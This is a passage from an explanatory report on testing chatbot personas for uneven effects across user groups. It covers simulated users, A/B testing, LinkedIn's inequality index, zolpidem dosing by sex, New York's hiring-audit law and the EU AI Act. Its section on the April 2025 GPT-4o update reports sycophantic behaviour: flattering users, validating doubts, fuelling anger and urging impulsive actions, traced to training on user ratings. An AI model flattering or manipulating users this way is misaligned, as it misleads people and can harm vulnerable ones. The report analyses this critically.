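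Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and the answers from real accounts were more varied for all nine. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of offline answers and Patagonia in 91 per cent, compared with 35 and 37 per cent of answers from real accounts. The other four prompts were benchmark questions with set answers. On one medical question, the answers from real accounts included all four possible answers, some of which never appeared offline. Wang and colleagues had picked questions on which the offline answers already varied, so these four don't show how often real use changes an answer.

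Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to personalisation, but some could have another cause, because the ChatGPT and Gemini products add more to the bare models than records of the user. ChatGPT, for example, adds OpenAI's own system prompt. A third set of answers, from newly created accounts, would separate the effect of the product from that of the user's history.

The participants came in equal numbers from four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Wang and colleagues report the variety of answers across all participants, not by group. They have released the data, so others could compare the groups, but each chatbot had only about 100 users per group. If a chatbot recommended Tesla to 35 per cent of users, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only large differences would be detectable.

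### When everyone gets the same answer

These methods all measure whether a chatbot treats groups differently, so one that responds identically to women and men passes them all, even if one group does worse with it. Questions rewritten in different styles come closest to capturing real differences between users, but they still measure only the model's answer, not what the person does with it.

An assistant that adapts well to its users could even fail these tests. If older people finished more tasks with slower, fuller explanations, giving them such explanations would help them but also count as unequal treatment. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that one reason to ignore a user's name is that it is an unreliable guide to who they are, but that adapting to a user's group might sometimes make the chatbot more useful. They also state that they could not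 determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

An evaluator choosing a persona should still run these tests, because they can reveal that a friendly assistant gives some users worse information. But passing them doesn't show whether the persona's effect on users differs between groups.

### Simulated users

Simulated users might provide a cheap estimate of that effect. The evaluator has a second model play a user with a particular profile, such as a retired teacher who is new to AI, and try to complete a task by talking to the assistant. The evaluator repeats this with friendly and direct versions of the assistant and compares success rates by group, as in an experiment with people.

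OpenAI already uses simulated users to test Astra's responses in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and scores the share of Astra's messages that comply with policy. These simulated users only have to produce difficult conversations. Measuring how a persona's effects differ between user groups is much more demanding, because a simulated user's success has to change with the persona in the same way as a real person's would.

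Wang and colleagues' experiment provides a limited check on realism. It compared real accounts with three kinds of simulated user, created by giving the model a profile, a random set of past chats or past chats relevant to the question. Profiles tended to produce more varied recommendations than real accounts did, while both kinds of chat history produced less varied ones. Even if the variety had matched, that would not show that simulated women got the same answers as real women. The simulated users were also only background text, and did not hold a conversation or attempt a task.

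Evidence on whether models can imitate particular groups is mixed. Truong and colleagues cite Fröhling and colleagues (2024), in which models assigned a race and political outlook rated the toxicity of texts much as comparable people did. Weeber and colleagues cite a comparison by Venkit and colleagues (2026), who found that profiles written by language models contained too many racial markers and too much culturally coded language, leading to stereotyping. Rating a text is also much easier to imitate than getting confused by an explanation or giving up on a task.

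Researchers often don't address whether their simulated people resemble real ones. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues examined 63 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 that used "synthetic personae" (invented profiles of a user or of a character for the model to play). Only 35 per cent of the studies discussed how representative the profiles were, and 43 per cent were aimed at an unspecified general population. Gender appeared in 25 studies and age in 19, but disability in only 5. About half mentioned no demographic traits in their main text. Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist that asks researchers to name the task, the target population and the source of the profiles.

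For comparing personas, some errors in a simulation are harmless. If simulated users succeed 10 points too often with every persona, the error disappears when the evaluator subtracts one persona's success rate from the other's. If the simulation exaggerates the benefit of friendliness equally for women and men, that error cancels when the evaluator compares the two groups. The error that remains is a difference between the groups in how far the simulation misjudges the persona's effect:

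simulated interaction = real interaction + (error in women's gain − error in men's gain)

Suppose a friendly persona really raises success by 5 points for everyone, but the simulating model has learned the stereotype that women respond more to warmth:

| | Real gain from friendliness | Simulated gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +5 | +12 | +7 |
| Men | +5 | +2 | −3 |
| Interaction effect | 0 | 10 | 10 |

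The evaluator would find a 10-point interaction effect that doesn't exist. Adding simulated users would make this worse, because the false result would look more certain. With 10,000 conversations for each combination of gender and persona, and success rates near 60 per cent, the standard error would be about 1 point. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 12 points and exclude the true value of zero.

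Researchers can find this error by simulating an experiment already run with real people and comparing the interaction effects. Kadoma and colleagues' experiment with writing suggestions would be useful for this because it found no significant interaction between gender and style among 738 people. A simulation that produced a large one would have failed. However, the model's training data may include published results, so an unpublished experiment would be a stricter test. A simulation that matches human results on one task may still fail to match them on another.

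Simulations can also make an experiment with real people more precise. Before the experiment, the evaluator creates a simulated counterpart for each participant from a questionnaire, runs it with both personas and uses the results to predict how well that person will do. The evaluator still estimates the persona's effect from the real results, but adjusting for the predictions removes some of the noise. If the predictions correlate with the real results at r, the number of people needed falls by a fraction of roughly r², so a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9 per cent, while 0.7 reduces it by about half.

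## How companies test and release a change of persona

A company with millions of users can compare two personas on real users instead of simulated ones by running an A/B test, which is a randomised experiment on the live product. Some users keep the current version, A, while others, chosen at random, get the new version, B. The company then compares the two sets of users on measures such as ratings or return visits, and usually releases the version with the better average.

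Random assignment makes the two sets of users alike, apart from chance differences, both overall and within any subgroup defined by traits people had before the test. A company that knows its users' ages can therefore compare the new persona's simple effects on people over 55 and on younger people. The extra cost is small because the company has no participants to recruit or pay. The main obstacle is that a company may know a user's country and subscription but not their gender or personality. Most testing software also reports mainly the average effect, according to Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), who describe a method they developed at the professional network LinkedIn in *Fairness through Experimentation*.

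### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

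OpenAI traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together reduced the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

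The update went through four kinds of review before release:

| Review | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Tests of misuse and of answers on topics such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
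| A/B test | A small number of users try the model | Users seemed to like it |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds details from employees. OpenAI had A/B tested a handful of candidate updates. Users preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and validating the user.

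The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the A/B test than to its own testers.

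OpenAI then committed to treating personality, deception and similar issues as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try some models early and comment on them.

### Whether results by group would have helped

OpenAI says it judges A/B tests on "aggregate metrics" such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It does not mention breaking down results by type of user, either in the test of this update or among the planned improvements.

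A breakdown by age or gender would probably not have stopped the release of the GPT‑4o update. If flattery raised ratings and return visits in every group, reporting results by group would only have made the update look safer. The problem was what OpenAI measured. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Fortune quotes a similar explanation, that flattering answers probably win a single comparison but users hate flattery when it is everywhere. Detecting that dislike would take a longer test, with or without a breakdown by group.

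Some group may still have disliked the update from the start. The people in the A/B test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users complained right after the release. If these users had made up a tenth of the test and their satisfaction had fallen by 20 points while everyone else's rose by 5, the average would still have risen by 2.5 points. OpenAI has not published the results that would show whether anything like this happened.

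The most serious harm seems to have affected a small group that ordinary demographic categories would not identify. In a sample of conversations analysed after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 per cent. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

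A company rarely knows who these people are before a test. It also can't safely define the group by signs of distress that appear during the test, because the new version may have caused them. But it can count all the users who show those signs and compare the totals for the two versions. In an A/B test with 100,000 people on each version, a rate of 0.07 per cent means about 70 people. If the new version raised the number to 105, the difference of 35 would be about 2.6 standard errors, enough to notice. Average satisfaction would barely change, and might rise if the people affected enjoyed the conversations. For this kind of harm, a better outcome measure would have helped more than a breakdown by group. At the time, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

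Return visits are a particularly doubtful measure of benefit. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares the release decision to a step of reinforcement learning. A company that releases only the updates that pass a retention test selects for models that keep people coming back, even if no engineer intended this. OpenAI's spokesperson argues that people return because ChatGPT is useful. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but the trial could not establish that their use was the cause.

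An A/B test also measures only how a new version differs from the one already in use. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. A test that compared HH with GG could not have revealed a fault they shared.

### LinkedIn's measure of inequality

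Saint-Jacques and colleagues wanted to detect uneven effects without having to choose the groups in advance. They point out that an algorithm can treat women and men similarly and still lead women to use the product less. Effects may also differ between groups that nobody is monitoring, such as members with strong and weak professional networks.

Their method uses the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income inequality between countries. For n users with results x₁ to xₙ, the index is:

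A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / average of x

Here xᵢ could be the number of tasks that user i completes in a week. The number ε (epsilon), which can't be 1 in this formula, sets how much the company minds inequality. The index is 0 when everyone has the same result and rises towards 1 as results become more unequal.

In an invented test with ε = 0.5, the inner power is a square root and the outer power is a square. Four users try a plain persona and four similar users try a friendly one:

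| | Plain persona | Friendly persona |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by each user | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 9, 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Average of the square roots | 2.24 | 2 |
| That average, squared | 5 | 4 |
| Atkinson index | 1 − 5/5 = 0 | 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 |

The usual A/B report would show no effect, but the index rises by 0.2. Someone who chose this ε would consider the friendly persona's results only as good as four tasks for each user, and so would give up 20 per cent of the total to make everyone equal. With ε = 2, the index for the friendly persona would be 0.64. Because the index depends so much on ε, a company has to choose ε before it sees the results.

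Saint-Jacques and colleagues set ε by asking decision-makers to imagine running a company with a million sessions a week, 95 per cent of them from half the users. Engineers could reduce that share to 70 per cent, but the total number of sessions would fall. The lowest total a person would accept determines their ε. For example, someone who would accept no fewer than about 749,000 sessions has an ε of 0.5.

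In each A/B test, LinkedIn calculates an inequality index for each version and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. It also estimates the effect on the whole membership, because a test on only some members can mislead. For example, if a feature is offered only to moderately and highly active members and helps only the moderately active, inequality falls among those tested but may rise across the whole site, because the least active members fall further behind. The same could happen if a company tested a persona only on paying customers.

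### What LinkedIn found

LinkedIn applied the method to every experiment it had run over about a year, thousands in all. Each month, a team picked the experiments with the largest effects on inequality, in either direction, and met the people who ran them. Many of these effects were unintended. When an experiment had increased inequality, the team usually recommended looking for the groups of users that accounted for the increase, for instance by comparing countries.

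Changes that were neutral on average were often not neutral for everyone. LinkedIn was promoting one feature that had no negative effect on the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal. The company eventually cancelled it. This is the paper's closest example of a release decision based on the index, but Saint-Jacques and colleagues do not report how much the inequality result contributed to the decision.

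In another case, LinkedIn found that an alert telling job seekers about new vacancies within minutes reduced inequality. Engagement rose among members with strong networks and rose more among those with weak ones. This was an interaction without a crossover, and the experiment's owners invested further in the idea. LinkedIn multiplied the published figures by a random number for confidentiality, so readers can't calculate the size of the effect from them.

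The method needs no demographic labels, so it would be useful for traits that a company seldom records, such as personality. Without labels, though, it can't identify which groups are worse off. In the example with four users, the two people who completed only one task could be women, beginners or introverts, and the company would need further data to find out.

An inequality index can also miss a crossover effect, because it depends on the spread of results, not on who has which result. Suppose introverts complete nine tasks each with the plain persona and extraverts complete one, and the friendly persona reverses this. Everyone's result changes by eight tasks, but the average and the index stay the same. If the friendly persona instead brought both groups to five tasks, the index would fall and the company might see this as an improvement, although introverts had lost four tasks each. Inequality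 falls when the people with the highest results do worse, which may not be what a company wants from a persona.

The index also adds nothing when the outcome is a single success or failure. If a share p of users succeed, each scoring 1, and the rest score 0, the index with ε = 0.5 is 1 − p, the share who fail. A company would need an outcome with more levels, such as the number of tasks each person completes in a month. LinkedIn mostly measured engagement, which has the same weakness as ChatGPT's return visits, because more equal use of a product is a benefit only if using it is good for people.

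### Letting users choose

Companies can also offer a choice of personas. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledged that one default could not suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week, and promised a choice of personalities. By November 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, and OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, was arguing that it was "well past the point of one-size-fits-all" (Simo, *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*).

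The menu has changed since then. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists four earlier options, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and five that OpenAI added that month. The current menu has a default and six alternatives, and no longer includes a nerdy option. Komando's *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (October 2026) counts five settings that control how ChatGPT talks. El Plural's *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (2026) covers eight assistants, including Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok, some with permanent settings and others that work better with written instructions.

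If users choose a persona for themselves, a company may not need results by group. An introvert who likes a terse assistant can select one without telling the company anything about their personality. The company doesn't have to guess a user's gender or assume that all older people want the same manner. Choice also accommodates differences within a group, which an average would hide. Letting users choose is simpler than using an algorithm to match personas to users, which Ju and Aral propose.

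The argument depends on people using the menu. In the invented crossover case at the start, the friendly persona raised average success by 5 points but harmed group B. If the friendly persona is the default and a share c of group B switches to the plain one, the average gain becomes 5 + 5c points. The gain is 10 points if everyone in group B switches and 5.75 points if 15 per cent do.

### How many people change the setting

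OpenAI has not published the share of users who choose a personality. The best available figure comes from *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses. The share of users may differ, and Nerdy may have been less popular than other options. If each of the six current alternatives to the default had the same 2.5 per cent share, together they would account for 15 per cent of responses, and the default for 85 per cent.

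OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o in 2025 after some paying subscribers asked for its warmth and conversational style. When it announced the model's retirement from ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure doesn't measure demand for warmth, since by then users could ask newer models for a warmer style.

Other claims about the settings are guesses. Komando writes that most people have never opened them, but gives no data. Weinberg, in *Most chatbot users miss this key setting*, only suspects that most people never touch them, and describes them as buried and full of intimidating blank text boxes. He also has a product to promote, since his company, DuckDuckGo, has added drop-down menus for tone and length to its chatbot.

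OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 people on how the company's models should behave, describes defaults as "powerful" even though custom personalities are available. It suggests that future work could define several defaults reflecting different perspectives. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the default tone or style of ChatGPT's everyday models between 22 January and 28 May 2026, including a more conversational manner in January and a more measured one in February. The notes give no results by type of user for any of these changes.

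A persona may also affect people who did not choose it. OpenAI trained its models to follow the Nerdy personality using a score that happened to favour metaphors about creatures. Answers from Nerdy contained two-thirds of all mentions of goblins in ChatGPT, but during training these mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026.

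OpenAI found the source of the goblin mentions by breaking down its results by personality setting. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces the company's figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881 per cent under Nerdy, 737 per cent under Quirky and 453 per cent under Cynical, and hardly changed under Professional and Efficient. The breakdown compares personality settings rather than user groups, but it shows how easily a company can split results by something it already records.

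### When people choose a persona that doesn't serve them

Even if everyone used the menu, they would choose what they like, which may not help them. Users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering model. Eder and colleagues found that people preferred assistants that shared their opinions. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October 2025 the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent.

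A single setting may also suit only some of a person's tasks. OpenAI recommends Friendly for planning and personal reflection, and Efficient for technical work and troubleshooting, but a change of personality applies to all of a user's chats. Someone who does both kinds of task has to change the setting each time they switch, or give instructions in each conversation.

A company could assign the starting persona at random to new users, leave the menu open to everyone, and record how many people in each user group switch. Comparing outcomes by starting persona would show how each default affects each user group, including people who never open the settings. If older users switched less often than younger ones, a poor default would affect them more. Comparing people by the persona they chose would not show which persona works better, because those people already differed. For example, users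 who choose Efficient may finish more tasks because they are more experienced.

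## Where reporting by group is already required: medicine, hiring tools and the EU AI Act

OpenAI can change ChatGPT's default tone without publishing results by type of user, but some other industries have to report by group. US drug companies have had to break down trial results by sex since the 1990s. Since 2023, employers in New York City have had to publish how often their hiring software selects women and men. The European Union will soon require the developers of some AI systems to provide figures on specific groups. Drug trials are the closest parallel to a persona test, because they measure what the same treatment does to different people.

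### Clinical trials by sex

In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to keep most women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials. It dropped this advice in 1993. That year, Congress passed a law requiring large late-stage trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects women or members of minority groups differently. The NIH takes "valid" to mean unbiased. It requires enough participants to detect a difference only if earlier evidence suggests that there is one.

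A 1998 FDA rule requires companies seeking approval for a new drug to present safety and effectiveness results by sex, age and race, regardless of who funded the research. The FDA may refuse to consider an application without them.

These rules produce many breakdowns that are too small to support a conclusion, and reviews that combine trials often don't use them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combines the trials of a treatment to estimate its overall effect. *Lack of sex-related analysis and reporting in Cochrane Reviews* covers 516 of its reviews from 2018. The reviewers gave descriptive data by sex, such as how many women took part, in 380 of them. They reported main outcomes or ran subgroup analyses by sex in only 142, and in 76 they discussed how sex, or the lack of such data, might affect the findings.

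### The dose of zolpidem

The sleeping pill zolpidem, sold as Ambien and under other names, is the best-known example of a recommendation changing because results were broken down by sex. About 9 million Americans received it from outpatient pharmacies in 2011, and 63 per cent of them were women. The FDA had approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes.

Driving simulations and laboratory studies later indicated that a blood level above about 50 nanograms per millilitre could impair driving enough to raise the risk of an accident. The FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013) gives the share of people who were still above that level eight hours after taking the drug:

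| Dose | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg, immediate release | 15% | 3% |
| 12.5 mg, extended release | 33% | 25% |
| 6.25 mg, extended release | 15% | 5% |

The first row comes from trials with about 250 women and 250 men. The 12-point gap is almost five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. An average over everyone in those trials would have been about 9 per cent.

The FDA told manufacturers to halve the recommended dose for women, to 5 mg for immediate-release pills and 6.25 mg for extended-release ones. For men, it asked manufacturers only to recommend that doctors consider the lower dose. The labels that the FDA approved that May list these as starting doses, so a doctor can still raise a woman's dose to the old level if the lower one doesn't work.

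The table shows a large difference between women and men but almost no interaction effect, because halving the extended-release dose lowered the share above the threshold by similar amounts, 18 points among women and 20 among men. The case for treating the sexes differently is that women started from a higher risk. A persona could produce the same pattern. If a friendly assistant raises older users' success rate from 40 to 50 per cent and younger users' from 70 to 80, older users do worse with either persona, but the friendly one is better for both groups.

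Sex explained only part of the risk. Men on 12.5 mg of the extended-release pill were more likely to exceed the threshold than women on 10 mg of the ordinary one (25 against 15 per cent), yet the FDA left 12.5 mg as an acceptable starting dose for men. Because 85 per cent of women on the old 10 mg dose were below the threshold in the morning, the new advice also lowered the dose for many women who did not have the problem.

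### The dispute over the lower dose

Greenblatt, Harmatz and Roth (2019), in *Zolpidem and Gender*, argued that the evidence did not support giving women a lower dose, which could leave their insomnia undertreated. The introduction to *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem*, a South Korean study, describes a reanalysis that supports this view. Women cleared the drug more slowly than men, and body weight did not explain why. But the drug worked equally well in both, and the reanalysis found no difference in adverse reactions.

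The two sides mostly accept the same blood-level measurements. They disagree about whether those were enough to justify a decision, or whether the FDA needed to see more women than men having accidents or feeling impaired. Blood levels are quick to measure and vary less than accidents, which are so rare that a trial of 500 people would hardly ever record one. For the same reason, a trial that finds no difference in adverse reactions may have been too small to detect one. The FDA also had to weigh the risk that too high a dose could cause a crash against the risk that too low a dose could cause a bad night, after which the doctor could raise the dose.

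The dispute has not changed standard advice. *Z-drug abuse and dependence*, a Brazilian clinical guideline, accepts that women have higher levels of zolpidem and more adverse effects, and attributes this to lower activity of the enzymes that break the drug down. But *Effect of CYP3A4 metabolism on sex differences in the pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics* notes that few drug labels recommend different doses by sex, as zolpidem's does, and gives desmopressin, a treatment for frequent urination at night, as another exception.

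Evaluators of personas must similarly choose what to measure. Satisfaction and trust, like blood levels of zolpidem, are easy to measure and plausibly related to the outcome that matters. However, simulations and laboratory tests had linked zolpidem blood levels to worse driving, while most experiments on personas have not established a link between what users say they like and how well they do.

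### How often differences by sex hold up

Cases like zolpidem are rare. In *Sex based subgroup differences in randomized controlled trials* (2016), Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues searched Cochrane reviews for comparisons of a treatment's effects in women and men. They found 109 comparisons in 41 reviews. Eight of these (7 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference in effect between women and men, when chance alone would produce five or six. They found little evidence that later research had confirmed these differences or that the differences mattered to patients.

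A second study covers subgroups of every kind. In *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2017), Wallach and colleagues examined 117 claims that trial researchers had made in the abstracts of their papers:

| | Claims |
|---|---|
| Made in an abstract | 117 |
| Supported by a significant test for interaction | 46 |
| Also planned before the trial | 13 |
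| Significant claims that someone later tried to confirm | 5 |
| Confirmed by a significant result | 0 |

Of the 117 claims, 71 lacked basic evidence that the subgroups differed. Only one of the 46 significant results had been adjusted for the number of tests. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only five attempts and some may have been too small. The 41 significant claims that nobody tried to confirm may be more worrying.

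Some researchers still want a breakdown by sex in every trial. *Sex, Gender, and the Regulation of Prescription Drugs* cites Shah and Morganroth (2012), who discuss drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm. International guidance suggested analysing results by sex when there was evidence of a difference. Shah and Morganroth considered this inadequate, since researchers who look only where they expect a difference will miss the others. Wallach and colleagues' results don't refute this argument, but they suggest that most of the statistically significant differences found this way will be false, so publishing a breakdown should not commit anyone to acting on it.

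### Judging a subgroup claim

Medical researchers have developed checklists for separating credible subgroup claims from the rest. One of the most recent is ICEMAN, which Schandelmaier and colleagues published in 2020. For a single trial, it asks five main questions:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference before the trial?
- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does a test for interaction make chance an unlikely explanation?
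- Did the researchers test only a few traits, or allow for the number they tested?
- If the trait is a continuous score, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

The third question uses a stricter standard than usual. If a p-value is between .01 and .05, chance is a likely explanation or, at best, it is unclear whether chance explains the result. Chance is an unlikely explanation only if the p-value is .005 or less. One clear failure on the list usually limits a claim to moderate credibility, and two usually limit it to low credibility.

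This test can be applied to two of the persona results. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people whose chatbot had a voice of the other gender ended up lonelier. The result easily passes the third question (p < .001), but its credibility would be low because Fang and colleagues had not predicted it and examined many other traits. Ju and Aral's results on pairing human and AI personalities would rate higher. They corrected for the number of tests and used continuous trait scores, and their largest results had corrected p-values of .002 or less. However, they had not predicted which pairings would work, which would limit the claims to moderate credibility even if their standard errors are right.

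### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces a human decision about hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

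The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the tool selects, and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors also have to report results for combinations of sex and ethnicity. Suppose that, among four groups of equal size, a tool selects 40 per cent each of white men, white women and Black men, and 28 per cent of Black women. The impact ratio is 0.85 for women as a whole and for Black candidates as a whole, but 0.70 for Black women.

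US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.70, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications, so a low one may reflect a difference in who applied, a fault in the tool or both. Differences between HUMAINE's age groups may similarly reflect their choice of topics.

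For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their tool falls outside the law because a human makes the real decision. Employers make that judgement themselves and need not publish it, so outsiders cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

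Employers with poor audit results also have an incentive not to publish them. Publishing a low ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim, while withholding it risks only a modest fine. Published audits are therefore likely to show better results than hiring software produces in general.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. New York State's comptroller audited its work between July 2023 and June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

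DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the auditors made 13 recommendations and that the department committed to most of them. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes the department's enforcement in general as more aggressive since then, under a new commissioner and with more money and staff. This doesn't establish that any employer has paid a fine over a missing bias audit. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also calls for a study of how the tools affect employees.

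A chatbot that interviews and scores candidates could fall under Local Law 144, whatever its persona. The audit would show whether women and men score equally well with the persona the employer chose. The law doesn't require comparing personas, so the employer wouldn't learn from the audit whether a different one would have narrowed the gap. The employer could find out by randomly assigning candidates to two personas and calculating the ratios for each.

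### What the EU AI Act asks about groups

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit. Two of the Act's provisions concern results by group.

The first requires a provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, these instructions must include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. The word "deployer" excludes people who use a system for private purposes, so someone chatting to an assistant at home has no right to these instructions.

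The second provision concerns the technical file that a provider keeps for regulators. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires the file to give accuracy for specific groups as well as the overall expected accuracy. The file must also describe the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and include signed and dated test reports. It is not public, but bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can ask market regulators for it when they need it for their work.

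According to the law firm CMS, a related rule requires training, validation and test data to have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. This should make it possible to report results by group, since a test set with no older people can't produce a figure for them.

Both reporting provisions concern the people on whom a system is used, who are not always its users. If a teacher grades essays with an AI assistant, the relevant groups are groups of pupils, and the provider might have to report that the assistant grades second-language speakers less accurately. A test of personas would instead check whether older teachers misunderstand the assistant's breezy explanations. Accuracy figures also don't measure whether people understood the answers.

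### Dates and missing standards

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and education were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that only rewrites a system prompt after the deadline could argue that the design has not changed significantly.

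One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have no official method for deciding which groups to report or how many people to test in each.

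### Whether a general assistant's persona is covered

A persona matters under these provisions of the Act only if the assistant itself is high-risk, and that depends mainly on what the provider says the assistant is for. The Act doesn't list friendliness or any other manner as a high-risk feature.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, because the Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed recruiters sorting CVs with the assistant. On this reading, the provider of a general assistant would have to either exclude such uses clearly wherever it describes the assistant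 or document the assistant's accuracy by group.

The guidelines are a draft and will not bind anyone even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expected the final version by the end of 2026. It also notes that even a chatbot with no high-risk use must disclose that it is a chatbot.

Customers who adapt an assistant can take on the provider's duties. Telling a general assistant to be warm and encouraging changes its persona but not its purpose. A company that also tells it to act as a recruiter and rank applicants may have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, and would then be responsible for the documentation.

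The Act's ban on harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability, has applied to every assistant since February 2025. A persona designed to pressure lonely older people into spending money could break this rule. The ban covers harm to particular groups, but it doesn't require companies to measure results by age, so a company could harm a group without having data that would show it.

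### Collecting data on users' traits

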